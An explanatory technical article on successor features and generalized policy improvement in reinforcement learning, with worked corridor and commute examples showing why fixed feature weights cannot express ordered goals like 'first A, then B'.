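# Ordered and history-dependent goals for reinforcement-learning agents that reuse policies through successor features

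## What does it mean to give an agent a goal as weights on features?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a program that controls a robot or a simulated character, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. If the designer changes the reward, an ordinary agent has to learn again more or less from the start. Successor features let an agent immediately reuse a library of learned behaviours for a new goal, provided the designer can write the goal as a list of weights, one for each measurable feature of what happens. Many ordinary instructions cannot be written this way because they depend on the order of events, such as "first A, then B". Researchers are trying several ways to give agents such ordered goals while keeping their ability to reuse what they have learned.

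### The decision problem

An agent in its environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) uses a version with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. The reward is likewise a function $r(s,a,s')$ of only the current state, the action and the next state, which makes it a Markov reward.

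A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum, $R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

To compare actions, the agent estimates action values. The value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. Given these values for one policy, the agent can get a policy at least as good by choosing the action with the highest value in each state. Many algorithms alternate between evaluating a policy and improving it this way.

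An action value is a single number that combines how the world unfolds under the policy with how much the designer values what happens. When the designer's valuation changes, every stored action value is out of date, even though the world hasn't changed.

### Features, weights and successor features

Successor features keep the two apart. They start from a feature vector $\phi(s,a,s')$, a list of $d$ numbers describing one transition. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, suggest thinking of features as salient events that may be desirable or undesirable. A task is then a weight vector $w$, with one number per feature, and the reward is the weighted sum:

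$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot w$$

The 2016 paper gives the example of a producer whose production line stays much the same while the prices of its goods fluctuate. The features record the goods, the weights are the prices, and a new price list defines a new task.

As Barreto and colleagues point out, this form does not limit the reward for a single task, since the designer can make the reward itself one of the features and give it a weight of 1. The form becomes restrictive when one fixed list of features has to serve many tasks, because each task must then be a weighting of the same list. Each feature also describes only one transition, however the designer chooses it.

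The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ of a policy are the expected discounted sum of the feature vectors that the agent will meet if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Each component is a forecast for one feature: how much coffee, how much distance. Putting the weighted sum into the definition of the action value gives

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \, \phi_{t+i} \cdot w \,\Big|\, s,a\Big]$$

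$$\phantom{Q^\pi(s,a)} = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \, \phi_{t+i} \,\Big|\, s,a\Big] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

The technique depends on moving $w$ outside the sum between the first line and the second, which is valid only because $w$ stays the same throughout the task.

The agent can learn $\psi$ with the standard methods for learning action values, because successor features satisfy the same recursive equation, with features in place of rewards. The idea goes back to the successor representation that Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, which has one feature per state and forecasts how often the agent will visit each. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these methods, places them between two older approaches. An agent with a full model of its world can predict almost anything about the future, but slowly. An agent that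 stores only action values acts quickly but is slow to adapt when something changes. Successor features are about as fast as stored values, and they adapt at once to a change in the reward, but not to a change in the world itself. If a door that used to be open is now locked, the agent has to relearn its forecasts.

### The commute

*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) gives a small numerical example. An agent travels from home to the office every day and stops at a café on the way. One route has length 4 and passes café A, which rates 3 stars for coffee and 5 for food. Nothing is random, so a route is equivalent to a policy. Without discounting, the route's successor features from home are just its totals for length, coffee and food.

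If the agent is late and has already had breakfast, distance counts 1.5 times as much as coffee, and food doesn't count. If it is just as late but hungry, food counts as much as coffee.

| | Distance | Coffee | Food | Value of the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals for the route | 4 | 3 | 5 | |
| Weights: late, already fed | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | −6 + 3 + 0 = −3 |
| Weights: late and hungry | −1.5 | 1 | 1 | −6 + 3 + 5 = 2 |

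The value changes from −3 to 2 between the two days without the agent learning anything new, because it multiplies the same three totals by different weights. An agent that had stored only the value −3 could not have computed 2, because the food rating did not contribute to −3. This is why it is useful to record features that currently have no weight.

### Combining stored policies

Evaluating a stored policy under new weights in this way has the name generalized policy evaluation. An agent with several stored policies can do it for all of them, and could then follow whichever scores best. Generalized policy improvement, or GPI, goes further and makes the comparison afresh in every state. For each available action, the agent looks up the value of taking that action and then following each stored policy $\pi_i$. It takes the action with the highest figure anywhere in the table:

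$$\pi^{\text{GPI}}(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$$

Barreto and colleagues proved in 2016 that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored one, from every state and for every first action. Suppose the agent picks an action because following stored policy 3 afterwards gives a high expected return. In the next state, it could keep following policy 3 and get that return. It departs from policy 3 only if another choice has an expected return at least as high, and the same holds at every later step, so switching never lowers the expected return. When the stored values are only estimates, each off by at most $\epsilon$, the resulting policy can fall short of the best stored one by up to $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20\epsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.9$.

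The combined policy can also be better than any of the policies it combines. The hungry commuter could have two more stored routes, one past café B and a long one through the park that visits café A and then café B. The best plan under these weights is to go straight to café A, then to café B and then to the office, which none of the three stored routes does. At home, the direct route past café A scores best, so the agent takes it. At café A, the agent compares the routes again, finds that the rest of the park route now scores best, and goes on to café B.

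That plan was available only because one stored route already linked the two cafés. Without that route, as Barreto and colleagues note, the agent would never go from A to B, however large the reward for the detour. This is because GPI calculates each figure in its table as if the agent takes one action and follows a single stored policy from then on. If an action is worth taking only because of a later switch between policies, its figure does not include that benefit, and the agent may not choose it. So GPI guarantees improvement on the library but not the best possible behaviour.

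In the first test in the 2016 paper, an agent moved through four rooms, picking up objects of three classes on the way to a goal. The value of each class changed every 20,000 steps over a sequence of 250 tasks. The agent with successor features earned more than double the average return of an earlier policy-reuse method, which earned about double that of plain Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values. A second test used a simulated two-joint arm with twelve target positions. The agent trained on four of them, and it also improved on the other eight.

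In the 2020 experiment, the agent learned two policies on a small grid, one that sought coffee and one that sought food. Its new task was to collect coffee while avoiding food. GPI produced sensible behaviour immediately, although the agent had never trained to avoid anything. Q-learning started far behind on the same task but overtook the GPI policy with enough training.

### When is the library good enough?

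How far GPI can fall short depends on how closely the new task resembles an old one. The 2016 paper bounds the loss by

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of a feature vector and the $w_j$ are the weights for which the agent already has optimal policies. A task close to a known one is safe, and a remote one may not be. In 2018 Barreto and colleagues extended the result to rewards that are not exact weighted sums of the features, at the price of a further term for the gap between the true reward and its nearest weighted sum.

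A convex coverage set (CCS) removes the first of these losses. It is a set of policies that contains an optimal policy for every weight vector. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, took the idea from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which agents balance several separate rewards. They showed that the two problems are the same if each feature is treated as an objective. Their main theorem states that GPI over a CCS is optimal for every weighting. This follows almost directly from the earlier guarantee, because the set already contains an optimal policy for the task and GPI does at least as well as any policy in the set. The theorem concerns the average return from the agent's starting states, so it does not guarantee optimal behaviour from states the agent would not normally reach. It also assumes that the weights are non-negative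 and sum to 1, so a quantity to be minimised, such as distance, has to enter as a negative feature.

The same paper gives a procedure for building the set. The agent first trains on the extreme tasks, in which a single feature has all the weight. It then finds the weightings at which the best stored policy changes and trains there next, since the largest shortfall always lies at one of them. The set is complete when no improvement is possible at any of these weightings. GPI can greatly reduce the training needed. In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, GPI needed only three trained policies to reproduce every other policy in the set.

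The size of the convex coverage set (CCS) is a small problem with only two features, but Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* that it often grows exponentially with the number of features. They look for a smaller library of policies by letting the weights vary from state to state.

Newer methods try to reduce the same losses in other ways. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) sorts the error of successor features with GPI into three sources: too few stored policies, a reward that is not linear in the features, and imperfect learning. Universal successor features avoid the first by learning one function that covers all weightings instead of a library of separate policies. Forward-backward representations don't need a fixed feature list and can in theory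 handle any reward function, though the framework defines a reward as a function of a single transition, which excludes non-Markov rewards. In a small grid world where every error could be computed exactly, the methods had similar total errors and differed mainly in where the error came from.

### Goals that depend on order

Carvalho and colleagues note that under GPI an agent's preferences are constant over time, so the weights do not change within a task. Fixed weights suit goals about amounts, such as more coffee or less distance, but no fixed weighting of the current step's features can express a goal about order. When the commuter visits café A and then café B, the goal did not specify that order. The map and the ratings happened to make it rewarding, and on a different map the same weights could send the agent to B first.

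The missing kind of goal is called a non-Markovian objective. Its reward or success depends on history that the current state does not record. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) formalizes this with a process identical to an MDP except that the reward is a function of the whole sequence of states so far.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent on a 12 by 9 grid that must go to the coffee machine and then to the office for a reward of 1. The agent observes only its position. Starting next to the machine, it can earn the reward by stepping left to the coffee, stepping back, and walking two squares down to the office. If it skips the coffee and walks straight down, it reaches the same square by the same last move but earns nothing.

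An agent that treats a history-dependent reward as Markovian can learn the wrong behavior. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) describes a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the robot's state leaves out whether a request is outstanding, it may learn to make coffee always or never, regardless of whether anyone has asked, depending on how often requests come and how much effort making coffee takes.

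Their coffee rule is one of three instructions that show what is at stake:

- Bring coffee only if someone has asked for it and has not yet been served.
- Serve food only if you have washed your hands and done nothing since to dirty them.
- Ask before you delete.

An agent might already have good policies for every act these instructions mention, including asking a question and deleting a file. But deleting the file is right only if the agent asked the question first, and weights on the features of the current step give the deletion the same reward whether or not it did. The agent needs the instruction in a form it can act on while reusing its existing policies.

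## Why can no fixed set of weights say "first A, then B"?

Fixed weights fail on "first A, then B" for three reasons. An agent that picks its action from the current state alone cannot carry out the plan. Even if it could, it would still receive the weighted reward for doing B before A. And successor features, which the agent stores for each policy, don't record the order of events. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so a change that solves one problem may leave another.

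### The same cell, two different moves

For example, an agent might start in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A is cell 1 and B is cell 5. Each move takes the agent one cell left or right, and from an end cell it can only move back inwards. The shortest way to visit A and then B takes six moves, two left and then four right.

This plan passes through cell 3 twice, and the agent has to go left the first time and right the second. The same is true of cell 2. But GPI compares the values $\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$, and the cell, the stored policies and the weights are the same on both visits, so the comparison gives the same result.

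Suppose GPI uses the features "entered A" and "entered B", both with positive weights, and a library of two policies, one that heads for A and one that heads for B. If A has the larger weight, the agent goes left from the middle and enters A. It can then only move back to cell 2, where A is one step away and B is three, so it turns round and enters A again. It keeps moving between cells 1 and 2 forever. If B has the larger weight, the agent visits B first.

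The argument assumes only that the agent sees nothing but its current cell and that the weights stay fixed, so a better library of policies does not help. In *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition*, Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues (2022) applied GPI to policies that follow one stored policy for a random number of steps, then switch to the next. "Head for A for a while, then head for B" is a policy of this kind, and the agent can evaluate it from what it has learned about the two parts. This partly corrects the short-sightedness that kept the commuter from linking two cafés. But as Thakoor and colleagues point out, the policy that GPI returns is still Markov. The switching policies improve the figures in the table, but the table still has one row per cell, so the agent's choice of action depends only on its current cell and not on whether it has already visited A.

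If the episode ended at A, the agent would not have to turn back within it. *Planning with a Learned Policy Basis to Optimally Solve Complex Tasks* (Kuric, Infante and colleagues, 2024) uses episodes that end as soon as the agent enters one of a set of exit states. An agent heading for A then never needs to know what to do in cell 3 on the way back. However, something other than the weights has to start the next episode and set B as the new goal.

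### Could the agent toss a coin?

A policy without memory can choose different moves in the same cell. GPI doesn't specify how to break ties, so an agent could choose at random between two equally good actions. An agent that moves left with probability 0.9 in each of the three inner cells will probably reach A first, and a run of moves to the right will eventually take it to B.

The first half works well. In two moves from the middle, the agent either reaches A (probability 0.81), reaches B (probability 0.01) or is back where it started. So it reaches A before B with probability

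$$\frac{0.81}{0.81+0.01} \approx 0.988$$

The second half is a disaster. Let $h_i$ be the average number of moves it takes to get from cell $i$ to cell $i+1$. From cell 1 the agent has to move right, so $h_1 = 1$. From any inner cell it spends one move, and nine times out of ten that move goes the wrong way and leaves two cells to make up:

$$h_i = 1 + 0.9\,(h_{i-1} + h_i), \quad\text{so}\quad h_i = 10 + 9h_{i-1}$$

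This gives 1, 19, 181 and 1,639 moves for the four cells, or 1,840 in all. An agent that remembered visiting A would need 4 moves.

| Chance of moving left in cells 2 to 4 | Reaches A before B | Average moves from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 16 |
| 0.7 | 84.5% | 65 |
| 0.9 | 98.8% | 1,840 |
| 0.99 | 99.99% | about 1.98 million |

Could a different probability in each cell do better? Somewhat, but there is a limit that applies to every memoryless policy. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the agent, standing in cell 3, reaches B before A. At the start, $\epsilon$ is the chance of getting the order wrong. After A, the agent has to come back through cell 3, and there it has the same chance $\epsilon$ of going on to B without first returning to A. It therefore needs $1/\epsilon$ attempts on average, and every failed attempt costs at least four moves, two to A and two back to the middle.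 Adding the two moves from A to the middle at the beginning and the two from the middle to B at the end, the trip takes at least

$$2 + 4\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon} - 1\Big) + 2 = \frac{4}{\epsilon}$$

moves on average. An agent that gets the order wrong once in a hundred runs needs at least 400 moves to get from A to B, whatever probabilities it uses. An agent that never gets the order wrong never reaches B at all.

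The coin blends two behaviours, going left and going right, each of which is correct at one stage of the task. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives an example of how badly blending can fail. A rat has a good route for getting a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, and another for getting the big piece and a small pink one. If it wants all three pieces and averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big piece and miss both small ones. The rat has to combine the goals first and then work out a route for the combined goal.

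### What does the weighted reward pay for?

If the agent had a perfect memory and could carry out any plan, would any weighting make it choose A and then B?

Without discounting, no fixed set of weights can give "first A, then B" a higher return than "first B, then A". The return is the number of visits to A times $w_A$, plus the number of visits to B times $w_B$. Both orders have the same visit counts, so their returns are equal under every weighting.

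Discounting brings time back in, and with it some trace of order. To give the weights their best chance, let each feature pay only on the first visit, which stops the agent from shuttling back and forth at A. Count the first move as time 0. A run that enters A at time $t_1$ and B at a later time $t_2$ earns

$$\gamma^{t_1} w_A + \gamma^{t_2} w_B$$

The designer wants this run to beat one that enters A at $t_1$ and never goes to B, so $w_B$ must be positive. It must also beat a run that enters only B, at $t_2$ or sooner, so $w_A$ must be positive too. With both weights positive, a run that goes to B and then A earns a positive return, which is more than it would earn by doing nothing or by making only one of those two visits. All of these runs fail the instruction, but the one that visits both regions in the wrong order gets the highest return among them.

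The wrong order also earns much of what the right order earns. In the five-cell corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, the right order earns $0.9\,w_A + 0.59\,w_B$ and the wrong order earns $0.59\,w_A + 0.9\,w_B$. With $w_A = 3$ and $w_B = 1$, the right order earns 3.29 and the wrong order 2.67. However large the designer makes $w_A$, the wrong order still earns at least 65.6% of what the right order earns, because it only delays the reward for A by four moves.

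A designer might settle for a reward under which the right order merely comes out on top. The trouble is that the weights needed for this depend on the map. Let B be $b$ steps from the start in one direction and A be $a$ steps in the other. If the agent goes to A first, it enters A at time $a-1$ and B at time $2a+b-1$. If it goes to B first, it enters B at time $b-1$ and A at time $a+2b-1$. Comparing the two returns, A first is better only if

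$$\frac{w_A}{w_B} > \gamma^{\,b-a}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{2a}}{1-\gamma^{2b}}$$

| Steps to B | Steps to A, the other way | $w_A/w_B$ must exceed ($\gamma = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 30 | 112 |

A designer who sets the ratio at 5 gets the right order in the second corridor and the wrong order in the third, though the instruction is the same in both. The designer therefore has to know the route to choose the ratio here. This undercuts the main attraction of weights, the ability to state a goal without first working out how the agent will reach it.

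Making the ratio of A's weight to B's very large, say a million to one, gets the agent to visit A first in corridors of this kind, up to some length. But this only makes A worth far more than B, which is different from requiring A before B. If the door to A is locked, the agent goes to B anyway, because B still gives reward. Likewise, an agent with positive weights for asking and for deleting will delete the file when there is nobody to ask.

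On other maps, no ratio of weights works. If the agent has to pass through B to get to A, it collects the reward for B on the way and has no reason to turn back after reaching A, because it has already collected both rewards. For example, if the only way to the coffee machine leads through the office, an agent told to get coffee and then go to the office will walk through the office, get the coffee and stay at the machine.

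One could also use the best linear approximation to the reward instead of exact weights, as Di Ventura and colleagues suggest, but for an ordered goal that approximation can be useless. Suppose the true reward is 1 for entering B after A and 0 for everything else, and the designer fits weights to recorded runs by least squares. The weight on "entered A" is 0, because entering A earns no immediate reward. The weight on "entered B" is the share of entries into B that followed a visit to A. If that share is half, the weight is 0.5 and the agent goes straight to B. If the designer then refits the weights to the agent's new runs, in which it never visits A before B, the weight on "entered B" falls to 0 too. The robot that learned to make coffee always or never, regardless of requests, had the same problem.

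All of these calculations except the last also assume that a feature can give reward only on the agent's first visit to a place. Such a feature depends on whether the agent has been there before, which a feature of the current transition cannot include. The designer therefore has to add some memory even to get a reward that ranks the two orders wrongly on some maps.

A reward that checks the order has to depend on more of the history. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025), for example, uses such a reward to train a learner to reproduce the steps of a demonstration video. At every step, the reward measures the probability that the learner has reached the subgoal in the last frame and has already covered all the earlier frames in the right order, so its value depends on the learner's whole trajectory so far. A reward machine, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic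 Reward Machines* (2025) describes it, keeps just enough memory to turn such a reward back into a Markovian one. The problem is not limited to the corridor, since Abel and Ho cite a theorem that in any finite environment there is some division of policies into good and bad that no Markov reward can express.

### Two policies with the same successor features

So far the agent has used successor features in the standard way, by multiplying them by weights. Replacing the weighted sum with a nonlinear function, such as a threshold or a neural network, would not recover the order, because a policy that always goes to A first can have exactly the same successor features as one that often does not.

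The argument goes through the policy's occupancy measure, which adds up how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = q_0(s,a) + \gamma\, q_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 q_2(s,a) + \dots$$

where $q_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at time $t$ and takes action $a$ there.

The occupancy measure $\mu^\pi$ determines every expected discounted total. The successor features from the start, averaged over the first action, are the sum over all states and actions of $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ times the expected feature vector for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The expected return is the same sum with rewards in place of features. So two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same successor features for any choice of features.

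RL Theory's lecture notes, *The Fundamental Theorem*, state that for any policy, however much it remembers, and any distribution of starting states, there is a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) traces this result to a 1988 proof by Borkar, and *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) has a version by Feinberg and Rothblum for processes that are certain to end. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) gives a proof aimed at reinforcement learning, where agents often mix several policies or update a policy while using it.

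The memoryless twin is easy to build. In each state, it takes each action as often as the original policy does on average, with the same discounting of later visits:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)}{\mu^\pi(s)}, \qquad \mu^\pi(s) = \sum_a \mu^\pi(s,a)$$

In a state that the original never visits, the twin can do anything.

To see why this works, think of visits as a flow. The agent is in state $s'$ either because it started there or because it came from somewhere else one step earlier. If $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, then

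$$\mu^\pi(s') = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} \mu^\pi(s,a)\, P(s' \mid s,a)$$

This equation holds even if the policy depends on history, because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Modern papers usually cite Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes for it. By the definition of the twin, $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ equals $\mu^\pi(s)\,\pi'(a \mid s)$. Substituting this into the equation gives one linear equation per state for the state visits $\mu^\pi(s)$, and the twin's state visits satisfy the same equations. Because $\gamma$ is less than 1, the equations have only one solution, so the two policies visit each state equally often. Since the twin also divides its visits among the actions in the same proportions, the two policies take each action equally often in each state.

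In the corridor one can work the twin out by hand. Let the run end when the agent enters B, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. The policy that remembers makes these six moves:

| Time | Cell | Move | Discounted visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | left | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | left | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 (A) | right | 0.81 |
| 3 | 2 | right | 0.729 |
| 4 | 3 | right | 0.656 |
| 5 | 4 | right, into B | 0.590 |

In cell 3, "left" accounts for 1 of the 1.656 discounted visits, so the twin goes left with probability 0.604. In cell 2 it goes left with probability 0.9/1.629, or 0.552, and in cell 4 it always goes right. The two policies have the same successor features from the start, 0.9 for entering A and 0.59 for entering B. Yet the policy with memory visits A before B in every run, while the twin does so in only 46% of runs. In the other 54%, the twin reaches B without ever visiting A.

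The totals agree because the twin tends to return to A in the runs that reach it, entering A about four times on average before it reaches B, and this offsets the runs that miss A. The problem also occurs without discounting. With $\gamma = 1$, the same method makes the twin toss a fair coin in cells 2 and 3. It averages one visit to A, one to B and six moves in all, as the original does, but it gets the order right in only one run out of three.

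Successor features lose information about order because they add up averages, such as the agent's chance of entering A or of entering B, that each describe a single moment. Order depends on two moments in the same run. Once the agent has averaged over runs and added up over time, it can no longer tell whether the visits to A and the visits to B happened in the same run.

So no function of the successor features, linear or not, can score these two policies differently. This also affects methods that don't use weights. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) works with the successor features of all policies, including ones that depend on past observations. A designer can use this collection for imitation by computing the discounted feature totals of some demonstrations and asking for a policy with the same expected totals. If every demonstration went to A and then B, the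 twin would match the totals and still get the order wrong more than half the time.

Limits on expected totals, such as a cap on how often the agent enters B, don't distinguish the two policies either. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the same construction for problems with such limits, where a memoryless policy must match both the expected reward and the expected cost of one that uses history. An older paper on these problems, *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*, showed that looking only at the current state is enough for an optimal policy.

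For ordinary weights there is a further consequence. If some weighting made the A-then-B plan optimal, the twin would be optimal as well, so the weights could never single out the plan. In this corridor they cannot even make it a joint winner, except in a trivial way. The plan goes both left and right in cells 2 and 3, so in each of these cells both moves would have to be equally good. Going left from cell 3 leads to cell 2 without any reward on the way, and going right from cell 2 leads back, again without reward. With $V_2$ and $V_3$ for the best achievable returns from the two cells, that means

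$$V_3 = \gamma V_2 \quad\text{and}\quad V_2 = \gamma V_3$$

With $\gamma$ below 1, both values have to be 0, and this forces $w_A$ and $w_B$ to be 0 too. The plan is optimal only when nothing matters and every other policy is optimal as well. (The designer who adjusted the ratio of the weights could do better than this because the features there paid only once, and the agent's memory of what had already paid was doing part of the work.)

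The theorem has two limits. First, the twin depends on where the agent starts, as RL Theory stresses. An agent that starts in cell 2 passes through cell 3 only on its way to B, so the twin for that start always goes right in cell 3, while the twin for a start in the middle usually goes left. A designer could therefore distinguish the policy with memory from any single memoryless policy by comparing their forecasts from every starting cell. But the task starts in one cell, and from there the policy and its twin have identical forecasts.

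The other limit concerns which policies one compares. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) considers only memoryless policies, because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce them. It proves that two such policies have the same occupancy measure only if they also produce the same distribution over entire runs. A nonlinear function of the occupancy measure could therefore, in principle, rank memoryless policies by how often they reach A first. To be sure of capturing the full measure, the designer would need a separate feature for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 50 for five cells and two moves and far too many for most real environments. Even then, the function could only pick the best memoryless policy, and in the corridor every memoryless policy either often gets the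 order wrong or takes hundreds of moves to get from A to B.

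## Would more features, or a fuller description of the state, be enough?

More features are enough only if the agent's state already includes its progress through the task. A new feature can distinguish two different transitions that should earn different rewards but have the same feature vector. But sometimes the same transition, with the same state, action and next state, should earn a different reward depending on what happened earlier. Every feature then has the same value each time, so the designer has to change what the state includes.

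For example, an agent might have to fetch a key and then go through a door that is never locked. If the state records whether the agent is holding the key, the designer can add the feature "went through the door holding the key" and give it a weight of 1. The designer can't define this feature if the state records only the agent's position. Similarly, a robot told to clear the floor and then switch off the light needs no memory if it can see what is still on the floor.

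### Goals outside the features

Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2023), in *Successor Feature Representations*, tested successor features on rewards that were Markovian but not weighted sums of the features. Their agent collected boxes and triangles, each orange or blue, in four rooms. The features recorded colour and shape separately, and the state included a record of which objects the agent had already collected.

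With these features, no weights can give +1 for orange boxes and blue triangles and −1 for blue boxes and orange triangles. The rewards for the two good kinds add up to the sum of all four weights, and so do the rewards for the two bad kinds, but these totals would have to be 2 and −2. Adding the feature "picked up an orange box" makes the intended rewards possible, for example with weights of −2 for orange, 0 for blue, −1 for box, 1 for triangle and 4 for the new feature.

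Reinke and Alameda-Pineda instead had the agent predict how often each combination of features would occur, which lets it evaluate a stored policy under any reward that depends on the features. They compared this method with ordinary successor features, which used the best linear approximation to the reward, over sequences of 300 tasks. The two did about equally well when the approximation was close, but successor features collected less than half as much reward when it was poor.

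Forecasting every combination of yes-or-no features amounts to having one feature per combination, and ten features already have 1,024 combinations. If a feature is added later, the agent also has to learn the stored policies' forecasts for it before it can use those policies for the new task.

Adding a feature also doesn't give the agent a policy that earns the new reward. Suppose the library has one policy that goes to the key and stays there, and another that goes straight to the door. When the agent is two steps from the key, every value in the GPI table is 0, because after any single action, the first policy never reaches the door and the second reaches it without the key. A value becomes nonzero only when the agent is one step from the key, where it can pick up the key and then follow the second policy to the door.

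### Goals outside the state

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward. Their question covers every possible list of features. Barreto and colleagues point out that with one feature for each possible transition, the weights are the reward function. So if no Markov reward expresses a task, adding features won't help.

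They considered three ways to define a task:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every acceptable policy must have a higher return from the starting state than every other policy. In the stricter version, the acceptable policies must also have equal returns.
- **An ordering of policies.** The designer might call some policies great, some good and some bad, and leave others unranked.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** The designer ranks runs of a fixed length, for example by whether the agent reached a goal safely and how long it took.

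Their main theorem states that for each of these definitions there are an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express. The proof uses a task like the logical operation XOR, "one or the other but not both". The agent makes one choice in a first state and another in a second, each time between actions 1 and 2, and it must choose each action exactly once. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the rewards for the two actions in the first state, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the rewards in the second. The returns of the two good runs add up to

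$$(x_1 + \gamma y_2) + (x_2 + \gamma y_1)$$

The two bad runs earn $x_1 + \gamma y_1$ and $x_2 + \gamma y_2$, and their sum equals that of the two good runs. So the good runs cannot both earn more than the bad ones. The same arithmetic applied to the boxes and triangles, but a feature could combine those two properties because they belonged to one object. Here the two choices happen at different steps. Changing the discount factor doesn't help either.

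Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. There are four acceptable policies, one for each direction, and no Markov reward ranks exactly these four above all others. This is partly a technicality, because a policy that goes left everywhere except in one cell it never reaches has the same return as "always left" but is not one of the four. The instruction also depends on the agent's last move, which the state does not record. If it did, the designer could give a reward of 1 for repeating that move.

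Abel and colleagues also give a method for finding a suitable reward or proving that there is none. Because a policy's return is its occupancy measure multiplied by the rewards, every comparison between two policies is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Given a set of acceptable policies, a linear program finds rewards that make them equally good and maximise their margin over every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single state. If the largest possible margin is 0, no suitable reward exists.

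Checking the neighbours is enough because a series of improvements, each in one state, can turn any policy into an optimal one. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy must pass through a neighbour before it reaches the acceptable set. The starting policy is therefore no better than that neighbour, which is worse than every acceptable policy. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies, but only 8 of them differ from any given policy in exactly one state. The method takes polynomial time, though the problem becomes NP-hard if the rewards can take only a few fixed values.

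They used the program to test 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, and it was higher when acceptable policies did not have to tie. Random sets of policies in tiny environments are not much like the instructions people give, so we can't infer from these shares how often a real instruction would fail.

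### How far the theorem reaches

The result assumes that the environment is finite, the discount factor is fixed in advance, rewards and policies are deterministic, and only the return from the starting state counts. Abel and colleagues also do not address whether an agent could easily learn from the reward.

The policies are also memoryless. The corridor plan needs memory, so it can't be in a set of acceptable policies or in an ordering of them. Only an ordering of trajectories can describe it.

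Markov rewards can express more tasks if they only have to make one desired policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that some Markov reward does this for any given deterministic, memoryless policy. For example, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do. But the designer then has to know the policy already, and the policy can't use memory. Skalse and Abate prefer to ask whether a reward ranks all policies correctly, because agents rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones well. By that standard, Markov rewards also fail for most risk-sensitive tasks and for "modal" tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done.

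The 2021 theorem holds only in some finite environments, although Abel and Ho cite it as holding in all of them. It fails in an environment with a single state, where a reward of 1 for each acceptable action expresses any set of such actions.

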